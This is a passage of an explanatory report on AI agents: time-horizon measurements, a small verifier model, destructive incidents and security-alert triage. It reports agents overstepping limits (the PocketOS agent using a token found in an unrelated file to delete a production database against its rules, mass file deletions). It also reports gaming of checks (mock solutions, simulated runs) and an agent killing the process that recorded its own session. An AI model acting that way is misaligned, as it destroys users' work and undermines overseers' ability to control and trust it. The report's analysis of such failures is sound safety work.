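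The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

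Tasks that take people longer also aren't always harder for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Increasing an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

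The tasks are unusually tidy, and most have clear instructions and an automatic check. The contractors didn't know the projects, so METR compares its horizons with what a new hire could do. Horizons can be very different in other kinds of work. In a January note, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use, where agents often misread the screen. The November update included some work that calls for judgement, and the results there were weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

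Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This undermines the extrapolations more than METR's measurements, but it is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 40-hour horizon can be trusted with a week of ordinary work.

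### If the failure rate were constant

People who use agents often need a success rate well above 50%. A simple way to estimate the horizon at a higher rate is to assume that every hour of a task carries the same risk of failure. The chance of success then halves with each additional $h$ hours:

$$p = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad t_p = h \log_2\frac{1}{p}.$$

This has the same form as the chain's formula for a clean run, with hours in place of steps. It treats every mistake as fatal. That is clearly wrong for software agents that recover 72% of the time, unless "failure" means only the mistakes they can't repair. Under this model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about 5.2 hours at 80% and only 14 minutes at 99%.

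METR measures success rates on tasks of many lengths, so the 80% figure can be checked. For Opus 4.6, METR's fitted curve puts it at a little over one hour, while the constant rate implies nearly four hours.

| Success rate | Opus 4.6, METR's logistic curve | 12-hour horizon, constant rate | 16-hour horizon, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 12 hours | 12 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | A little over 1 hour | 3.9 hours | 5.2 hours |
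| 99% | Under 30 seconds (implied) | 10 minutes (implied) | 14 minutes (implied) |

METR's curve for Opus 4.6 is much flatter than a constant rate would predict, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. For a 24-hour task, the chance of success is about 40% on METR's curve and 25% under a constant rate.

Pooling easy and hard tasks could also explain this, because the mixture would give a flatter curve overall even if the failure rate were constant within each task. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore often means that an agent can do half of the tasks, and for many tasks a second attempt would have the same result as the first.

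The comparison isn't decisive, because the logistic curve may be too flat. METR found that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten it. When it replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With a 50% horizon of 9 hours, a constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so the two curves would be fairly close. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure rise or fall during a task, and it predicted held-out results about as well as the logistic curve.

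Nobody has measured the 99% figures. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and one broken task could distort the result. For Opus 4.6, the two models give the same 50% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ more than twentyfold. A company that needs an agent to succeed 99 times out of 100 should test it on its own tasks.

### Finding the mistake with a small model

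A time horizon counts only whole runs, so a developer can't use it to find which step to fix. Rahman and colleagues built the TRAVERSE benchmark to test whether a model can find that step. It contains 1,423 agent runs with 44,341 steps in total. The model reads the task and the run, then identifies the first mistake or answers that there isn't one.

Six strong general-purpose models did badly on the runs that contained a mistake. The table shows how often each one chose exactly the right step and how often it came within three steps of it.

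| Model | Software, exact | Software, within 3 | Command line, exact | Command line, within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

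The team concluded that it was much easier for models to tell whether a run contained a mistake at all, but its scores don't support this very well. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the runs with a mistake, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than two thirds of the runs with a mistake. GPT-5.5 had the best F1 score, a measure that accounts for both missed mistakes and false alarms, at 69.9%. About half of these runs contained a mistake, so flagging every run would have scored 67.5%. On the command-line runs, the best score was 88.2%, and flagging every run would have scored 85.7%.

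The team then trained its own verifier, Scout, from a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The training labels marked which steps were wrong but didn't explain why, so the team had Gemini 3 Flash explain every step of each run, given the correct labels, and repeated this until the verdicts in the explanation matched the labels. Scout first learned to imitate these explanations on 1,904 software and command-line runs. Then, during reinforcement learning, it wrote four analyses of each run, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely.

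The scoring had to deal with the fact that most steps are correct. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that Scout leaves alone and $R_i$ the share of wrong steps that it catches. If the score were the average of the two, Scout could get 0.5 by calling every step correct. The team multiplied them instead, and added a smaller reward for the right verdict on the whole run. For a run that contains a mistake, the reward is

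$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v,$$

where $v$ is 1 if Scout reports a mistake somewhere in the run and 0 if it doesn't. Take a run with 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones.

| Scout's answer | $R_c$ | $R_i$ | Average | Product | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Every step is wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Catches 2 of the 3, with 3 false alarms | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

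For a run without mistakes, Scout gets the full reward of 1 if it flags nothing, and 0 if it flags anything. This still leaves some incentive to call every run correct, because more than half of the labelled runs contained no mistake. Rahman and colleagues report that Scout nevertheless did not lean strongly toward either flagging mistakes or calling runs correct. On 258 runs not used in its training, it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models. They also report that Scout could locate mistakes in the science runs, although it had not trained on any.

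Scout can also choose among several attempts by the agent at the same task. It estimates the chance that each attempt is correct, and the harness keeps the one with the highest estimate. The table compares this method with a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 and with using Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose from the same attempts.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | Scout chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
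| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is large in percentage points but amounts to seven or eight more tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the best single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 76.8% in one attempt, 1.2 points less than Scout. On BixBench, choosing with Scout raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

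These gains came from Scout's verdicts on whole runs, so they don't show that finding the exact step is useful. They also require at least one successful attempt to choose from. Running Scout while the agent is still working might help more, because the agent could stop and go back as soon as Scout flagged a mistake. Rahman and colleagues propose this but have not tested it. False alarms would matter more during a run, because each one could interrupt an agent that was doing the right thing.

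## Working around obstacles and the damage it can do

Agents also run into obstacles they did not cause. A disk fills up, a password stops working or a script fails to run, and the agent has to find another way to finish the job. An agent that gave up each time would be of little use, but some agents have got around an obstacle by deleting a database or a user's files.

### Seven ways to respond

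An agent that is blocked can respond in roughly seven ways. The examples below assume an agent working on the shop's software.

| Response | Example | Safe if | Unsafe if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with a correction | An import fails because the agent mistyped a file name, so it corrects the name and tries again | The failed attempt changed nothing | The first attempt saved half the prices, and the second saves them again |
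| Use another tool | The editing tool can't open a huge price file, so the agent edits it with a script | The agent has kept a copy and compares the two | The script lacks a check that the editing tool had |
| Replan | The currency service is offline, so the agent uses last week's exchange rates for its tests | The rates stay in the tests | The rates end up in real invoices |
| Relax a requirement | The import must finish within a minute but takes three, so the agent raises the limit | The user agrees to the new limit | The agent reports success and doesn't mention the change |
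| Free up resources | The disk is full, so the agent deletes some files | The agent made the files and can make them again | The agent hasn't checked what they are |
| Use access it happens to find | The agent's login can't change a table, but an old file contains an administrator's password | The owner says the agent may use it | The agent treats finding the password as permission |
| Stop and ask | The agent can't tell whether "1,250" means 1250 or 1.25 | It leaves the software working while it waits | It stops halfway through a change and the shop goes offline |

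Much depends on scope, meaning the systems, data and actions that the people in charge have authorised for the task. Deleting temporary files that the agent created is normally in scope, but deleting a colleague's folder is not. An action can be in scope and still be irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects with the means at hand. This depends on the circumstances as much as on the command, since a company can restore a deleted table only if it has a recent, tested backup.

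The agent's assumptions matter most when the action is irreversible. If $p$ is the chance that the assumption is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, and $c$ the cost of checking, a check that would settle the question is worthwhile when

$$pL > c.$$

Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a folder holds only temporary files, but deleting it would destroy 500 hours of work if the agent is wrong. Deleting the folder without checking would destroy five hours of work on average, while opening it first takes a few seconds.

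### An audit of unsafe actions

Rahman and colleagues audited their 2,518 runs for unsafe actions, including runs where the agent solved its task. A keyword search flagged possible cases, and a language model then read the whole run to judge whether each action was necessary and reversible and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 65 actions. It rated all of them unnecessary for the task and 75% irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. The most common actions were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). Many came late in a long run, when the agent cleared files or freed resources to continue.

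In one run, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Another agent killed the process recording its own session, and that run also counted as solved. Some agents relaxed the requirements until none remained, by writing mock solutions or simulating a finished run. They did this mostly on open-ended tasks with no automatic check.

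Of the roughly 1,150 solved runs in the study, one judge flagged 3 (0.3%) as having hidden irreversible damage, and the other flagged 14 (1.2%). Rahman and colleagues report that the judges differed more on this than on any other question, though the kinds of actions they flagged were similar. The finding that every flagged action was unnecessary may partly reflect how the judge chose what to flag, since it could easily have regarded a necessary deletion as safe and not flagged it.

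The study had labeled the steps as correct for 54% of the actions. For example, deleting someone's experiment to make room doesn't necessarily lead away from solving the task, so it wouldn't count as a mistake. A verifier trained on such labels, as Scout was, may therefore learn to accept these actions.

The paper also states that a keyword search alone would have missed 77% of the actions. That is hard to reconcile with its description of the search as the source of the candidates, unless the judge flagged other actions as it read. These runs were all benchmark tasks, so probably nobody lost real work in them. In 2026, however, several users reported losing real work to agents.

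### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. An agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using, and its founder published an account about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

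The agent was Cursor's and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor and Anthropic are separate companies, though *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) wrongly says Anthropic operates Cursor.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for trying out changes. It came across a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, on the company's cloud provider, Railway. It needed an access token to do that and found one in an unrelated file, where PocketOS had stored it for adding and removing web domains. The agent sent Railway a single request, which required no confirmation, and the production data was gone nine seconds later.

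When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The agent wrote this after the deletion, so it may not describe what led to the action and is weaker evidence than the "confession" Crane calls it. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against running irreversible commands unless the user asked for them. Crane confirms that the instructions contained such rules, so the agent went ahead with the deletion despite them.

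Other accounts differ from Crane's on several details.

| Detail | Crane | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's access | It was working in staging and found the token by itself | Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access" |
| The token | Nobody can limit a Railway token to one operation, environment or resource | Railway offered narrower tokens, but this one had access to the whole account |
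| The backups | They were stored in the volume and disappeared with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies at another site |

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. Both sides may be partly right about the token. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, which contradicts Crane. But those limits restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions limits on what it can do only for outside applications that log in on a user's behalf. If PocketOS had chosen a narrow token for managing its production domains, that token might still have been able to delete the production volume. Abdelwahab also concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

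PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars that weekend, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

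Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent. The thread does not establish whether an agent was involved.

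Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. According to Railway's documentation, one command for deleting files no longer runs if an AI agent calls it. Only the delay would have helped PocketOS, because its agent bypassed Railway's command-line tool and sent the request directly.

### 48,000 files behind Windows links

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, so the details come from news reports. Nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

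InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes a developer using Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. Claude Code was supposed to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The report says the first ten of eleven jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the test environment, a copy of the project called the mirror.

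The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk, in this case to the developer's working files. The new script treated them as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted the files it found.

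Antipov (2026) gives the counts from the script's log in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, a report on a Russian security site.

| | Files deleted |
|---|---|
| In the old mirror, as intended | 7,332 |
| In the working project | 48,218 |
| Total | 55,550 |

The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message, because it had broken something. By then the script had finished.

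A dry run, which lists the files a script would delete without deleting them, could have revealed the problem because the list would have been more than seven times as long as it should have been. The individual paths might have looked harmless, since a file reached through a link appears to be inside the mirror. The script could also have checked each file's true location and skipped any file outside the mirror.

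The developer also had not saved a current copy of the project to a remote repository, and the local version history was in a folder that the script reached. The list of file names survived, but the stored contents did not, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. Claude Code has a sandbox, but Antipov points out that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux.

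Users of other agents have reported similar losses. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user reported losing about 240 GB on a second drive, where they had redirected several Windows folders. Another asked Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project and said it began deleting the entire C: drive. Both were using versions of GPT-5.4, and both accounts are unverified.

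### A production database used as a test one

In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a command that looked harmless did the damage. The case rests on a single Reddit post.

A developer asked Claude Opus 5 to rework some comparison pages on a personal website. The agent was connected to the site's production database and had permission to run commands and fix problems by itself. It used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to run `migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a structure. For part of this work, Prisma needs a "shadow" database that it can empty and rebuild, and the agent gave it the address of the production database.

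Prisma emptied the database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of files. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two of the tables disappeared because the old files didn't include them. The agent stopped, checked the damage and admitted to the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered part of the data from backups and could rebuild much of the rest from other sources.

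The name `migrate diff` doesn't suggest deletion, so a filter that blocked words like "delete" and "drop" would have let the command through. A person asked to approve it might have done the same, a problem covered in the section on dividing decisions.

### What METR's collection records

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gathers cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In June 2026 it listed 44.

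| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's published model reports | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that reported anonymously | 2 |

METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope, and for deception. Of the 44 incidents, 25 had elements of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so ordinary monitoring could have caught all 44.

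The collection covers only deliberate acts, so it would leave out the incident with the 48,000 files if the agent really mistook the links for folders. It also leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and chose the incidents it found most interesting. Nearly half of the incidents in the collection come from Anthropic's reports, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more detail than other companies. METR can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much worse incidents.

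The page also doesn't count how much people used the agents, so nobody can work out a rate from it. The number of incidents in any such collection is

$$N = U \times r \times d,$$

where $U$ is the number of runs, $r$ is the share that produce an incident, and $d$ is the share of incidents that end up in the collection. The page gives only $N$. If the 44 came from a million runs and the collection missed nothing, there was one incident in about 23,000 runs. If they came from a billion runs and the collection caught 1% of incidents, there was one in about 230,000. The audit by Rahman and colleagues does have a known number of runs, but they were benchmark runs with older models.

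### Would a person have done the same?

A common reply to these cases, which has some merit, is that people make the same mistakes. A person can confuse staging with production, and a careless script deletes files just as quickly if a person wrote it. Railway built its delayed deletion for people using a website, and Abdelwahab had described the feature before the PocketOS case. Reddit users mostly blamed the developer who lost the 48,000 files for neglecting basic practice, according to a summary of the discussion quoted by InternetUA.

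Abdelwahab argues that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of the task that can drift. Abdelwahab also argues that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. In the July and September cases, the agent reported the damage on its own. But Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error. On Railway's forum, johanstivenrengifo reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that an agent asked to analyse a connection error had deleted the database and set up an empty one.

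The PocketOS case is the hardest to describe as an ordinary human mistake. Many people might have deleted the wrong volume, but fewer would have responded to a login problem in a test environment by searching unrelated files for a token and using it to delete storage without asking anyone.

Even if agents were more careful than people, they could still do more damage in total because they run more commands. If an agent were a tenth as likely as a person to make a destructive mistake with any one command, but ran a hundred times as many commands, it would make ten times as many such mistakes. Nobody has published comparable rates for people and agents, so we don't know whether agents are more careful. Even if they are, that doesn't weaken the case for safeguards, since most of them work the same way whoever runs the command.

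### What backups, credentials and test copies would have changed

| Safeguard | PocketOS | 48,000 files | Production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent backup in a separate place | A short outage instead of a weekend without recent bookings | The developer restores the project and loses only work done since the backup | Less to rebuild, as the existing backups covered only part of the data |
| Narrow permissions | Railway refuses the request, if the token can't delete volumes or can't reach production | The script fails at the first link, if the agent can write only to the mirror | Prisma can't empty the tables, if the agent's account can only read them |
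| Test copy | Already in use, but the token also worked on production | Already in use, but its links led to the originals | Prisma empties the copy |

PocketOS and the developer with the 48,000 files were both using a test copy, but each copy was connected to the real data, and the agent either followed that connection or went looking for it. Owners should therefore check a test environment for links, shared storage and stored passwords that lead out of it before running an agent there.

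Narrow permissions would have prevented the damage in all three cases, provided they limited both what the agent could do and where it could do it. But an agent with read-only access can't repair a database and will stop more often to ask. Backups only help after the damage is done, and they don't include changes made since the last copy. But they also help with mistakes nobody foresaw, as long as the agent can't delete them.

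## Investigating security alerts

An agent that investigates security alerts can work with read-only access, so it has little chance to delete anything. The most serious mistake it can make is to dismiss a real attack, which then continues while the security team looks elsewhere.

### One alert, query by query

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou show in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* how their agent investigated a real alert from a university security operations center (SOC) in November 2025. The alert reported that a university address had contacted an outside server and the traffic matched the signature of SteamCleanup, a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker hidden access to a machine).

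| What the agent needed to know | Where it looked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Did the connection happen? | Network logs in one SIEM | Connections to the server about a minute after the alert |
| Is the server dangerous? | VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security scanners | 17 of 95 scanners flagged the domain name, and none flagged the numerical address |
| Which machine made the connection? | Logs in a second SIEM | The machine's internal address |
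| Which device had that address at the time? | The university's log of address assignments | A device name |
| Whose device is it? | The university's directory | A Windows computer and its owner |

The agent could plan the order of the last two look-ups in advance, but it needed the result of each look-up to know what to search for in the next. The log of address assignments was in Eastern time, five hours behind the alert's timestamp. If the agent had searched the log without converting the time, it could have found nothing or the wrong computer.

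The agent concluded that the computer was probably compromised and recommended isolating it. The section on dividing decisions discusses whether an agent should take that step itself. *OpenSec* (2026) points out that a model can classify alerts well and still isolate machines it should have left alone.

The report overstated the evidence. It called the domain a confirmed control server for the backdoor, although most scanners had not flagged the domain and the agent never checked what was running on the computer. Escalating the alert was still reasonable, because an analyst could check the computer next.

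### Why a wrong dismissal costs more

An agent that escalates a harmless alert takes up perhaps ten or fifteen minutes of an analyst's time, but if it dismisses an alert about a real attack, probably nobody will look at that alert again, and the attacker can go on to steal data or take over other machines.

Let $p$ be the chance that an alert is real, $M$ the cost of missing an attack and $W$ the cost of an unnecessary review. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

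$$pM > (1-p)W, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{W}{W+M}.$$

If a missed attack does a thousand times as much harm as a wasted review, the agent should escalate any alert with more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. In practice, a wasted review does more harm as the queue grows, because analysts busy with harmless alerts can miss real ones.

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) give a second reason to treat the errors differently. They argue that an agent that wrongly escalates an alert has usually found something ambiguous, while one that wrongly dismisses an alert has more often failed to investigate properly. *SIR-Bench*, their benchmark built at Amazon Web Services, therefore weights catching attacks nine times as heavily as rejecting false alarms.

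Their own agent missed 14 of 475 attacks (2.9%) and wrongly flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases (26.6%). It did worst on false alarms about malicious files, flagging more than half of them, probably because the logs showed little of what happened inside the machines. Amazon's records suggest that human analysts catch 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms, but those analysts worked on different cases and under time pressure.

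An agent can also reach the right verdict by guessing from the type of alert. Begimher and colleagues therefore counted the new facts, meaning those not in the alert, that the agent they tested found. It found an average of 5.67 per case. On real attacks, it found about 42% of the new facts that the team's security engineers had listed.

### Five methods on the same alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) compared five common ways of organising an investigation. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, published in October, fed four days of recorded logs into a working SIEM. Labels in the original data marked which events belonged to an attack, but the agents could not see them. Each agent received one alert and had to decide what to search for.

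The comparison used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. All five methods used GPT-4.1 and the same search tools. The two figures marked "about" follow from other results in the paper.

| Method | How it works | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its decision | About 51% |
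| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after reading the last result | About 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises its decision | 70.2% |

The simplest method missed the fewest attacks and was also the cheapest. Direct-Prompt used about 5,000 tokens per alert, while Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000.

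The methods often missed different attacks. Together, they caught 199 of the 225, so a team that escalated every alert flagged by any method would have missed under 12% of the attacks. It would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts and investigated every alert five times.

### Empty searches and self-review

ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, and 30.3% when at least one did. The other methods showed the same pattern, and four of the five dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding no records.

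When an agent's search finds no records, the alert may still be a real attack, because the agent may have searched the wrong time window or looked for the wrong name. Dismissing the alert is still usually correct, because most alerts are harmless. Across the five methods, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks.

Empty searches can't explain most of the failures, because the other 391 missed attacks came from investigations that had found some records. Attacks that leave few traces may also be harder to judge, so the comparison doesn't prove that the empty results caused the dismissals.

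Self-review made things worse.

| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions repaired | 16 | 25 |
| Correct decisions broken | 79 | 132 |
| Main effect | False alarms rose from 8 to 65 | Attacks caught fell from 121 to 67 |

Self-Refine changed its conclusion 95 times, and in 74 of those cases it had not retrieved any new records. It had only reinterpreted what was already in its context, much like the coding models that reread their own work without running it.

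Self-Refine's review could spoil far more decisions than it could fix because most were already correct, as with revising code that probably works already. The paper's figures imply that Self-Refine was right about 1,130 of the 1,247 alerts before the review, which then corrected 14% of its wrong decisions but made 7% of its correct ones wrong.

The agents also did no more work before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

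### AIDA's four roles

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these habits. It divides the investigation among four roles that can add evidence and decisions to a shared ledger but can't change earlier entries.

| Role | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist | The alert, the evidence so far and any request from the Judge | Asks for up to five searches, then commits to a decision and cites its evidence |
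| Executor | A search request | Runs the search and records whether it found something, found nothing or failed |
| Adversary | The decision and the evidence | Looks for contradictions, or for missing evidence that could change the decision |
| Judge | The decision, the challenge and the evidence | Settles the alert or asks for another round, up to a limit of three rounds |

The Executor is ordinary software, and the other three roles each use a language model. The Adversary never receives the Strategist's private reasoning, so it has to judge the decision from the evidence.

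The Judge applies a stricter rule to dismissing alerts than to escalating them. It can escalate an alert when there is concrete evidence of malicious activity. It can dismiss one only when evidence explains the activity as harmless or the investigation was complete enough to justify closing the alert, so a search that found nothing isn't sufficient.

In one case, the alert was for a successful email login. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes, concluded that a script was responsible, and proposed escalating the alert with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that the logins all came from one internal address, that none had failed, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge agreed with the Adversary and correctly dismissed the alert.

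AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%) among the 1,247 alerts. It escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), 12 of which were harmless. Since 18% of all the alerts were attacks, AIDA's escalation rate was close to ideal, while the five simpler methods escalated too few, at 8.5–14.0%. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

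### Where the improvement came from

The Adversary and the Judge cut false alarms from 43 to 12 but did not reduce the number of missed attacks. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's decisions, all of them decisions to escalate harmless alerts. The Strategist had already found the same 218 attacks without them. The Judge never requested a second round.

A smaller test with 300 alerts supports this. The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. Removing only the Adversary made no statistically clear difference, although it cut token use by more than half.

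The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of its advantage over ReAct, which also chooses its searches one at a time. According to these instructions, a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, a lack of related events doesn't make an alert harmless, and the alert itself may be the only evidence of a scan. The team refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording, but did not test whether the five simpler methods would have done as well with the same advice.

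The alerts were also easier to separate than the low scores suggest. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA. No SOC could rely on such a filter, because ordinary visitors cause web errors too. The benchmark has no harmless alerts from these rules, so it hardly tests whether an agent can distinguish an attack from harmless activity that triggers the same rule.

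Nearly all the attack alerts came from reconnaissance, in which the attacker searched a website for hidden folders and weak points. Only two involved an attempt to gain administrator rights, and AIDA missed one of them. It also missed all three alerts from a scan of network services.

The team compared the five methods on only one attack scenario but tested AIDA on a second, which also included password cracking, remote commands and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in that scenario and wrongly flagged 2 of the 317 harmless ones. This is encouraging, but 20 alerts are too few to show how well AIDA handles each stage of an attack.

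GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the team tested no leading commercial model from 2026. On the 300 alerts, Qwen3.5, an open model with only 9 billion parameters, matched GPT-4.1's overall score with AIDA. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, caught 9% of the attacks.

### When real attacks are rare

Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH. In most SOCs they are far rarer, and that changes what an escalation means. If $\pi$ is the share of alerts that are real, $s$ the share of real attacks that the agent escalates, and $f$ the share of harmless alerts that it escalates, then the share of escalations that are real is

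$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2%. If a security operations center received 10,000 alerts and only 10 were real attacks, AIDA would raise about 117 false alarms at that rate. Even if it caught all or nearly all of the real attacks, only about 8% of its escalations would be real.

| Error rates from | False alarms | Real attacks escalated | Share of escalations that are real |
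|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA, main test | 117 | 9.7 | 8% |
| AIDA, second scenario | 63 | 9.5 | 13% |
| Amazon's agent on SIR-Bench | 2,662 | 9.7 | 0.4% |

Even the 8% would be a big improvement for the analysts. They would review 127 alerts instead of 10,000, and one in 13 would be real instead of one in a thousand. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey for the vendor Prophet Security in which the median organisation received roughly 100 alerts a day. At that rate, the 127 escalations would be spread over more than three months, but a large SOC can receive 10,000 alerts in a day.

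For half of its escalations to be real, an agent could wrongly escalate only about 10 of the 9,990 harmless alerts, a twelfth of AIDA's rate. AIDA's rate is itself uncertain, because 12 false alarms in 1,022 harmless alerts could, allowing for chance, correspond to between about 67 and 204 in 9,990. Three rules produced 96% of the harmless alerts in the test, so a SOC with a different mix of alerts could get a very different rate.

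Overall accuracy does not reflect any of this. An agent that dismissed all 10,000 alerts would miss every attack but still be right 99.9% of the time, compared with about 98.8% for AIDA.

### Stronger models on an easier task

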